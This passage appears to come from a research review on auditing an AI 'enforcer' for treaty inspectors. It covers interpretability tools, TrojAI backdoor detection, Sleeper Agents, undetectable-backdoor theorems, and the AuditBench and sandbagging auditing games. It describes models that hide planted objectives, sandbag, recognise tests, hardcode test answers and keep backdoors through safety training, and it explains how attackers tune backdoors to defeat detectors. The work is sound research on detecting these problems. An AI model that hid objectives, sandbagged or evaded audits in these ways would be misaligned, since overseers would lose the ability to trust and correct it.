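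Circuit tracing tracks how features affect one another. Researchers replace some of the model's layers with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does instead of just describing its activations. They can then follow one input through the model. In an example Sawant and Krejčí describe, a feature for Michael Jordan and a feature for sport combine into a feature for a discussion about basketball. This gives researchers a hypothesis about how the model reached its output, which they test by changing the activations.

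He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how much testing such hypotheses need. In their experiments, they run a model on one input, replace the activations of a few components with those from a second input, and check whether the output changes to fit the second input. If it nearly always does, those components are enough to carry the relevant information, and the smallest such set is the circuit. The number of experiments depends on D, the amount of information per experiment that separates the actual model from the nearest one for which the claim would be false. To keep the chance of a false certificate below α, one needs on average at least

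log(1/α) / D

experiments. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number of experiments is enough.

They then tested this on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. Before each audit they registered the claim and predicted how many experiments it would take. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, 89% of them within the predicted range, as well as a claim about how a model refuses requests. This is good evidence that researchers can gain precise and reliable knowledge about parts of a large model. It also supports publication, because outsiders need the weights to run these experiments. For one pair of very small networks, He and colleagues proved that tests of inputs and outputs alone could never tell them apart, while recordings of a single internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

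But the claims are narrow. A typical one is that a certain number of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text) are enough to carry the answer in one type of task. A claim about how an enforcer recognises extortion would involve a much vaguer concept and probably many more components.

### Asking a second model, and reading unspoken words

Researchers can train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, instead of labelling features one by one. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, feed these activations into the trained model, called the oracle, and ask it questions in plain English. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without using it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game. Oracles trained on a wider variety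 of tasks did consistently better, including on questions quite unlike their training.

A correct answer from an oracle is hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that the oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. In that case, its answer would add nothing to what the inputs and outputs already show. The oracle is also a neural network, and a government that relied on it would want to know when it is wrong.

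In the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. To read an activation vector h, they multiply it by J and use the model's own last step to convert the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model produce.

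The words the lens shows often appear in neither the input nor the output. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7. When researchers gave a model fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud". It also sometimes showed that a model had recognised that it was being tested, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed those representations, the model could behave worse. An inspector who watched only an enforcer's outputs during a simulated invasion would miss this recognition.

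Changing these representations also changes what the model does. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

The activity that the lens can read accounts for less than 10% of the variation at any layer and holds about 25 words at a time. The rest includes routine processing, which is enough to write fluent Spanish. If an enforcer handled some situations by routine, the lens might show little of how it decided. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. For example, it covers only single-token concepts, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

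The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Why several explanations can fit

Suppose an activation vector is (1, 1). One sparse autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), which researchers labelled "foreign", and (0, 1), which they labelled "army", so it represents the vector as "foreign" plus "army". Another has learned the direction (1, 1), labelled "invasion", and represents the same vector as "invasion". Both reconstruct the vector exactly. But a foreign army may be there by invitation, so two inspectors using different autoencoders could draw different conclusions from the same activations about what the enforcer had detected.

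This happens whenever there are more directions to choose from than values in the vector. The Jacobian lens has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the same activation can be written as a sum of them in many ways. They prefer sums with few terms, but call the choice of how many to allow "somewhat arbitrary". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different features. The broader groups of directions that the features span are more stable, so inspectors could trust coarse descriptions more than fine ones.

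Networks with the same behaviour can also work differently inside. A study by He and colleagues trained 30 small networks on the same task, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Two of the larger language models they audited recalled certain facts perfectly, one with a circuit of two attention heads and the other with three. Circuits can change during training while accuracy stays the same.

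This means that an explanation of one version of a self-improving system, such as the night watchman, may not fit the next. Researchers may not have to start over with each version, though. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components that carried it out changed, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two models share an explanation without first finding that explanation.

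### Explanations that hold only for some inputs

The hand-built network with ten weights shows how an explanation can fit every test and still be wrong. If a researcher tests the network only on lists that begin with a positive number, v is always zero after the first step, so the two weights that carry v forward appear to do nothing. The researcher deletes them as a check, and the network still gets every test right.

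For the input (−3, −1), the intact network's first step gives (0, 3), the second gives (2, 0), and the scores are (2, −2), so the network correctly picks −3. Without the two weights, the second step gives (0, 1) and the network wrongly picks −1. The researcher missed this because the deleted weights matter only when the first number is negative, and he never tested such an input.

With ten weights, anyone would notice this by reading the equations. In a language model, researchers find circuits by running the model on a chosen set of prompts, and they can't read the equations to see what the set left out. He and colleagues measured the circuits of some older language models on 2,048 pairs of prompts, all of one type. If inspectors study how the enforcer handles invasions of countries with working governments, they may find a circuit that explains every case they studied but might play no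 part when the government has fled or split in two.

Hu and colleagues stress that a model can contain information it does not use. A probe might show that the enforcer's activations encode whether a host government consented, even though this information does not affect its decision. Switching off a component is a better test, but other components sometimes compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. A component that looks unnecessary in one situation may therefore be essential in another.

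### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about how completely they should try to understand a network. ARC thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the tasks that the networks in AlgZoo perform, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand the AlgZoo networks.

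Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, defends the ambitious view in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can work out that rate from how the model functions. Until someone can, he argues, nobody can tell which changes in its inputs would make it fail. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity in their fields, and he expects neural networks to be no different in principle. The riskier assumption is that finding an explanation won't be much harder than training the network was. He thinks this is less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant.

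Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about a general theory of deep learning, but the theory they expect would mostly predict averages and broad statistics. An enforcer could behave well on average and still act disastrously in one case.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers should choose a concrete problem and judge a method by whether it helps, even if most of the network remains unexplained. The record so far largely supports this pragmatic view. Full explanations have not got beyond a few hundred weights, while partial methods have produced certified claims about models with billions of weights and shown that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

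To know how an enforcer would act in a novel case, however, the treaty powers would need something close to what Christiano hopes for, which is more than the pragmatists promise. The partial methods are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. A government that found an alarming circuit could refuse to sign the treaty. If it found nothing, it would have learned little unless it knew how often its tools catch such circuits when they exist. Researchers can measure that rate only in models where they have hidden something themselves.

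## Finding hidden triggers in a published model

A backdoor is the hardest thing for outside inspectors to find, because the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger, and random tests almost never include the trigger. A model that pursues a hidden objective all the time at least produces suspicious behaviour that inspectors can examine.

Inspectors who have the weights can search them instead, since whatever makes the model respond to the trigger must be there. The largest test of how well this works was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the programme's final report.

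### How TrojAI tested its inspectors

The organisers had in mind a buyer who must decide whether to trust a finished model from an outside supplier. The buyer has the weights but knows little or nothing about how the supplier trained them. A government that receives only an enforcer's weights and running code would be in much the same position.

Testers led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced 19,264 models and put backdoors, which the programme calls trojans, into about half of them. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. In each round, research teams received some models labelled clean or compromised and used them to develop a detector. NIST then ran the detector, without human help or an internet connection, on models the team had never seen. The main score in later rounds was the AUC, which is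 the chance that the detector rates a random compromised model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In the first rounds, a coloured polygon on a picture of a traffic sign made the model misclassify the sign. Later polygons worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some triggers tinted the whole picture like an Instagram filter. In another task, a software agent had to cross a grid without stepping in lava, but it walked into the lava if five lava squares formed a cross. The testers laid out the lava at random, so this trigger could appear without anyone tampering with the agent's input. An enforcer's trigger could also appear without tampering, for example as an odd formation of trucks in a satellite photo.

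TrojAI's teams had a big advantage over treaty inspectors because they were given labelled models made in the same way as the ones they had to judge. Inspectors would have no such models, since there would be only one enforcer. But they could spend months on a single model and use their own judgement, which TrojAI's rules excluded.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for backdoors without running the model. A program calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. A second program, trained on models labelled as clean or backdoored, learns which statistics tend to go with a backdoor.

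One of the simplest versions uses only the final layer of an image classifier, which scores each class by adding up weighted features of the picture. In most designs, the feature values are never negative. Suppose a trigger makes the model call any picture a speed-limit sign. The speed-limit class then has to score highly on the features of all kinds of pictures, so it develops unusually large positive weights. If the weights add up to about 2 for every other class and to 6 for speed limits, the inspector has good reason to suspect a trigger.

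An attacker can reorder a network's units without changing what the network does. This moves the weights and makes a detector that relies on their positions less accurate. To counter this, one team sorted each layer's weights by size, which raised the detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of small image classifiers.

Detection is much easier if the inspector has a clean earlier version of the model, because subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only the changes. TrojAI's testers trained models from scratch where they could, partly to make detection harder. The benefit of having an earlier version is a good argument for publishing an enforcer's intermediate checkpoints as well as its final weights, but subtraction would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the checkpoint.

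### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. To test an image classifier, a program takes some clean pictures of stop signs and calculates which pixel changes would make the model more likely to answer "speed limit". It makes a small change of that kind and repeats the calculation until it has a single patch that makes the model label nearly all the pictures "speed limit". A large enough patch will fool almost any classifier, so the program finds a patch for each class and compares their sizes. If one class needs only a tiny patch and all the others need big ones, the model probably has a backdoor. The calculation runs backwards through the network and normally needs the weights, so publishing them makes this method possible too.

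Text is harder, because nobody can change a word by 1%. The teams got around this by having the program adjust blends of all the words in the vocabulary. It might start with a blend that is 3% "river" and 2% "copper", change the percentages to make the model misbehave more, and gradually force the blend towards a single word.

For large language models, a team led from Purdue University built BAIT, which searches for the response instead of the trigger. When an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with a fixed text, the model tends to complete that text when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a response to a range of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues in the same way across those prompts. After writing "No", a clean enforcer might continue in many ways, depending on the situation.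 BAIT would flag an enforcer that nearly always continued with "action is required under Article 4".

### Accuracy by type and size of model

The table below lists the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for each method in rounds from 2022 onwards. The last column includes a few related methods that examine how a model reacts to its inputs without reconstructing a trigger.

| Models | Average file size | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
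|---|---|---|---|
| Agents crossing a fixed lava grid | 0.3 MB | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | 8 MB | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 61 MB | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Agents crossing a random lava grid | 69 MB | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Image classifiers | 145 MB | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 149 MB | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.93 |
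| Question-answering models | 572 MB | 0.97 | No figure |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12.7 GB | No figure | 1.00 |

When one team kept the data and the type of trigger fixed, weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew. Larger networks have more spare weights, so an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. But size explains little of the difference between rounds. Weight analysis did far better on the question-answering models than on the network-traffic detectors, even though the question-answering models were about nine times as large. The task and the way the testers inserted the backdoor seem to have mattered at least as much as size.

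Most of these scores are impressive, but a treaty power would have to decide about a single model. Suppose its inspectors think there is a 10% chance that the enforcer has a backdoor, and their detector catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If the detector flags the enforcer, the chance of a backdoor rises to only 50%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1%. That would be reassuring, provided that the detector also catches 90% of the kind of backdoor a state would plant.

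### The language-model rounds

The perfect score for language models comes from just 12 test models. If half of them were compromised, a detector that ranked them at random would get a perfect score once in 924 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the backdoors were easy to find, because each one linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and the models had memorised these so thoroughly that their outputs revealed them. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

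The Purdue team also tested BAIT on 125 language models, including the 12 from TrojAI. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods the team had adapted. The team could access three of the models, all OpenAI's, only through the company's online service. So BAIT, the best detector for language models, doesn't need the weights, as long as the inspector can see the model's next-word probabilities.

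For the round in October 2024, the testers removed the fixed response. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a made-up product, often in words that were not in its training data. BAIT then has no fixed text to search for. A sophisticated backdoor in an enforcer would probably be more like this. It might have no characteristic sentence, only a tendency to conclude that one state's invasions fall outside the mandate.

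Reese and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science, rather than by a particular phrase. They conclude that large language models present "an unsolved security challenge" because there are too many possible inputs and the newest triggers are too subtle for traditional methods.

Attackers can also adapt to the detectors. One of TrojAI's own teams designed a way to strengthen backdoors so that they defeat gradient-based trigger inversion, the kind that works backwards through the network. A state that secretly put a backdoor into an enforcer could run every published detector on it before release and revise the backdoor until none of them detected it.

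### Natural trojans

Many models have weaknesses that act like backdoors though nobody planted them. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a classifier may learn to recognize cows by the grass. Reese and colleagues call such learned shortcuts natural trojans, and an attacker who discovers one can use it like a planted trigger.

Natural trojans caused many false alarms in TrojAI. In object detectors, patches that exploited ordinary weaknesses could succeed more than 50% of the time, while TrojAI's reconstructions of real triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. A program called Ex-Ray tries to tell the two apart by checking which internal units a patch affects. If a patch turns stop signs into speed-limit signs by affecting largely the same units that distinguish real stop signs from real speed-limit signs, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check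 improved one earlier trojan detector's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

The difference between a planted backdoor and a natural one would matter less for an enforcer. Suppose nearly all the relief convoys in its training data had white trucks, and the enforcer learned to let white trucks pass. An invader could then paint its vehicles white. The states at risk would want the builder to fix this flaw whether or not anyone had intended it, and trigger inversion might help them find it. But a government rehearsing an invasion on its own copy of the model could run the same search.

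If inspectors found a phrase that stopped the enforcer from acting, a builder who had planted it could claim that training had produced it by chance, and the weights alone might not show whether that was true.

### Detectors that fail on new kinds of model

A detector that works on one type of model often fails on another. Reese and colleagues found that the general approach might carry over from images to language, but adapting it took teams a lot of work. Some detectors failed even on other models of the same type. TrojAI's testers took detectors from three successive rounds of image classification and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detector from December 2020 did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after.

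Some detectors did transfer well. One that another team developed on the fixed lava grid reached an AUC of 0.98 on the random grid without adjustment. It measured how small changes in what the agent saw affected its decisions, and clean agents treated lava as something to avoid while compromised agents did not. BAIT also got a perfect score on a revised set of language models on its first attempt. Both methods are based on an idea about how the backdoor works, which may be why they transferred better than detectors that had only learned statistical patterns from labelled models.

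Inspecting an enforcer is seriously hampered because nobody could supply hundreds of labelled enforcers to train a detector on. Inspectors could plant backdoors in smaller models of the same design and practise on those, but they would then have to assume that their methods still worked on a much larger system, against an attacker who had used a different method to plant the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

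If inspectors can't be sure of finding a backdoor, they might try to destroy any that exists. Near the end of the programme, TrojAI set this as a separate task. For a compromised model, the score was the share of the trigger's success that the repair eliminated, multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary ability that survived. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 80% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 60% to 57%, the score is

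(0.80 − 0.20)/0.80 × 0.57/0.60 = 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71

On image classifiers, one team scored above 0.9 with a program that corrected the network's activations as it ran. The results for language models were much worse. In a set of results from December 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after its repairs. Even 0.52 overstates its success, because the score gives full credit for clean models, which have no backdoor to remove. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

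Ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor. Reese and colleagues review *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which researchers gave language models backdoors that survived later safety training. Training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they hid the behaviour better. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that no backdoor remains.

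### What theory rules out

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish certain backdoored networks from clean ones, even with access to all the weights, so better detectors will not find every backdoor.

The proofs cover only certain networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers in one direction. The first layer must be random and fixed, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. For these networks, even a test with unlimited computing power could detect a backdoor only slightly better than by guessing. One earlier proof covered networks with a single hidden layer. Another covered some larger networks and language models, but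 only ones that contain deliberately scrambled circuits even when their makers are honest. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that construction far from practical.

These results show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that typical models have them or that anyone could put one into a language model of the usual design. The published code would also reveal the architecture, so the treaty powers could refuse any design that a proof is known to cover. But the theorems mean that no efficient detector can work on every network, so inspectors who find no backdoor haven't proved that the enforcer has none.

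A defender may not have to find the trigger in advance if they can recognise it when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano and colleagues study this kind of defence against an attacker whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If both sides have unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning, that is, working out a function from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means writing a function so that nobody can work out how it operates. Large language models are probably flexible enough for this impossibility result to apply, though an ordinarily trained model need not be anywhere near the worst case.

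A user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Reese and colleagues credit theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues with showing that this could be practical. As a toy example, suppose a network should multiply its input by 3 but has a backdoor that makes it give a wrong answer for 7. A user who needs the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 5, and enters 12 (7 + 5) and 5 instead. The network returns 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, which is correct. The user doesn't need to know about the backdoor, because the network never receives 7 as an input.

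This trick depends on knowing that the correct answers follow a simple rule, so that the user can combine the answers to other questions into the one they need. Nobody knows of such a rule for deciding whether a puppet government's consent counts. Filters and monitoring during operation may block some triggers, but the surest protection is to keep attackers from inserting a backdoor, which depends on who controls the training.

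## Audits of models with planted objectives

A hidden objective is a goal or preference that a model acts on but does not disclose when asked. Unlike a backdoor, it can affect behaviour in many ordinary situations. An enforcer that secretly favoured one power might show this bias in its warnings, threat assessments and handling of many minor disputes. Inspectors with a private copy of the model could look for the pattern.

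Researchers use auditing games to measure how well audits work. A red team trains a model to have a secret behaviour, and a blue team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. Because the red team knows the answer, researchers can score the blue team. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists use to study disease.

### The 2025 hidden-objective game

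Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their hidden objective involved a reward model, a network that imitates human ratings and scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a language model may learn to give answers that score well instead of answers that people would like. For example, if the reward model gave high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, the language model might add chocolate to every recipe. The red team trained a language model to exploit such errors and not to reveal that it was doing so.

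The blue teams used behavioural tests, interpretability and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference was due to the data. But a government that received only an enforcer's weights would lack the training data samples that the successful teams relied on.

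A blue team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the secret. That makes it hard to compare tools.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. They planted each behaviour in four models, trained in different ways, for a total of 56. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or withholding information from users who might harm animals.

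The researchers taught half of the models the behaviour with 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. They taught the other half with 40,000 documents about imaginary tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and then told these models that they were PRISM-4.

Many of the models readily confessed when asked, which a competent deceiver would not do, so the researchers trained them not to confess. An automated system pressed the models for confessions, and another model rewrote their answers to remove the admissions. The milder version of the training used only the rewritten answers, while the tougher version also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

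The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model and change the target's system prompt, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of target model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It gives the target plain text to continue, without the usual markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A model trained to conceal information as an assistant may reveal it when continuing a document. The next best tool, at 53.2%, has the target write the user's side of the conversation, and the third, at 51.6%, supplies the first words of the target's answer. All three used a helper model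 to generate up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Without the helper, they did no better than chat.

The researchers also tested five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering (which add a vector to the activations to push the model towards honesty or confession) and the logit lens (which shows what word the model is leaning towards partway through its layers). How much they helped on average depended on how the target had been trained:

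| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder training | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder training | Roughly none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Tougher training | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Tougher training | Down 3.8 percentage points |

Steering towards honesty was harmful overall and cut the success rate to 22.3%.

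The models in the last row were the hardest to audit. Success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, compared with 51.3% for the models in the first row, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. The best tool leads because of its results on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training and 82.6% after the tougher training. Given those results, its overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained by demonstration.

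If a government has an enforcer's weights but doesn't know how the builder trained the enforcer, it can't tell which of these success rates applies to its own inspectors.

### From a clue to the right conclusion

Some models had a planted scepticism of AI regulation that appeared only when they discussed specific legislation. One of these models was trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. Using chat alone, the investigator found its scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

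Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the models rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the models had to write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Inspectors could similarly have an enforcer write the incident reports it expects to receive. If the reports kept mentioning a particular border, inspectors would know to test how the enforcer handles incidents there.

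Often, though, the investigator had a good clue and still missed the behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Some targets cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the test answers into their code. The sparse autoencoder found a clearly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, summaries of earlier conversations described a model getting more and more enthusiastic, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

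Tools could also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up these false leads. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used that tool.

A stronger investigator would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Checking a hypothesis is still much easier than thinking of one. An inspector who suspects that the enforcer lets white trucks through can test this in an afternoon, but no tool in AuditBench reliably leads investigators to the right hypothesis.

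The researchers also found a behaviour that nobody had planted. When they scanned 11,060 transcripts for side effects, they saw that some models continued past the end of their answers and made up a reply from the user. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts they sampled. They traced it to a mistake in the data for the tougher training, where 11.2% of the examples on average had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Outsiders could have noticed the behaviour by reading outputs, but they would have needed the training data to find the cause.

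### Models that hide their abilities

An enforcer might also hide its abilities, which is called sandbagging. For example, it might be able to recognise every army's disguised vehicles but deliberately miss one country's during testing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave a blue team the weights of five models. Two of them performed worse on some tests than they could, and the other three were harmless. The blue team also had a small model that it knew to be harmless, for comparison.

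In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It thought each of the three harmless models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger. One of the harmless models was a copy of the comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, and the team was 95% sure it was sandbagging. The team probably exaggerated these percentages, since the rules rewarded confident verdicts, but it was still wrong about which models to suspect.

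The weights did contain useful evidence. The team used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. Probe scores were clearly raised across many tasks for the sandbagger that the team wanted to deploy. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and they failed on the other sandbagger, so the team didn't rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether they improved on the rest of the test. The sandbagger it had missed improved so much that the team raised its estimate that the model was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have restored the other sandbagger's performance, but the team had run out of time to try it on the relevant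 test. By then the team had become less suspicious of that model, and the team finished with two of the five right.

The method also produced false alarms. One harmless model improved by 10 percentage points on a science test after training on one answer, so the team kept suspecting it. Most models have some ability they don't show by default, and an improvement doesn't reveal whether the model was hiding it.

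For an enforcer, this kind of training would be most useful on questions with known answers. If one labelled photograph made the enforcer good at spotting a country's vehicles, inspectors would have reason to think it already had the ability. Inspectors would learn less from training about what the enforcer would choose to do. If they train it to warn an invader and it then warns invaders, they have learned that it can, but they have also changed the disposition they wanted to measure.

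### Do auditors need the weights?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to a model's weights helps auditors find faults. Questioning the model can't rule out a fault, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can train the model to pass. With the weights, auditors can search for failures by working backwards through the network, as trigger inversion does. They can also change the activations directly, which may expose a failure even if nobody has found the input that would cause it. And they can fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities.

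Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that might pander to a user's politics. Auditors with black-box access can only try more conversations, but auditors with the weights can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them.

This test would be less useful for an enforcer, which has to identify whose army has crossed a border in order to warn the right government. If no classifier could detect that information in its activations, that would be excellent evidence of impartiality, but the information will be there even in a perfectly fair system. Inspectors would have to work out how the system uses it.

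*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Black-box tests provide concrete evidence about the system under audit, whatever its internal design. A model may act differently when it recognises a test, so the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Still, any explanation of an enforcer's weights has to be consistent with what the enforcer does when inspectors run it.

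AuditBench's three best tools are black-box tools, which never look at the weights or activations. This counts against Casper and colleagues less than it first seems to, because the tools need control over the raw input, including the markers that separate the user from the assistant, and many online services don't offer that. Sheshadri and colleagues treat ordinary chat, the 35.5% baseline, as roughly what most services allow. Anyone with a private copy of the model can use all three tools, so publication helped auditors most by letting them run experiments that an operator might not have permitted.

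Further training, the most effective method in the sandbagging game, also requires the weights or an operator willing to do it, as does swapping activations or switching off part of a network. Inspectors can use these methods on an enforcer and learn from the results even if they can't explain what any of its weights do.

Such experiments can be done without public release. Casper and colleagues suggest remote access that lets auditors run any procedure on the weights without copying them, or inspections at the developer's premises. As a precedent, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities. They also want auditors to have the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results, none of which come with the weights. The hidden-objective game and the faulty data in AuditBench both support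 giving auditors this material.

### Training a model to report on itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tune hundreds of copies of a base model, each with a known behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, and another adds errors when asked to fix spelling. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They attach this adapter to a model with an unknown behaviour and ask it the same questions.

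AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool and 53% with the next best tool in the same experiment. The 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% above, because the figures for the older tools differ from those in the current version of AuditBench. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter was less successful with a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 game. That model had 52 habits that exploited the reward model's errors. Its outputs disclosed 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never the aim of pleasing the reward model. An inspector would therefore have had a list of odd habits without the aim that connected them, and the aim is much more useful for predicting what an enforcer would do in a novel case.

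For the two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0% of the answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging. The adapter therefore gave a weak signal.

The adapter works best when the behaviour is not already in the base model that the inspectors start from. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours both ways. The models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added to the base model later, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in it. Inspectors who had only the finished enforcer would have to use it as the base for their copies, so the lower rates are the better guide. An earlier checkpoint might help, as it does with backdoors.

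### Planted behaviours and natural ones

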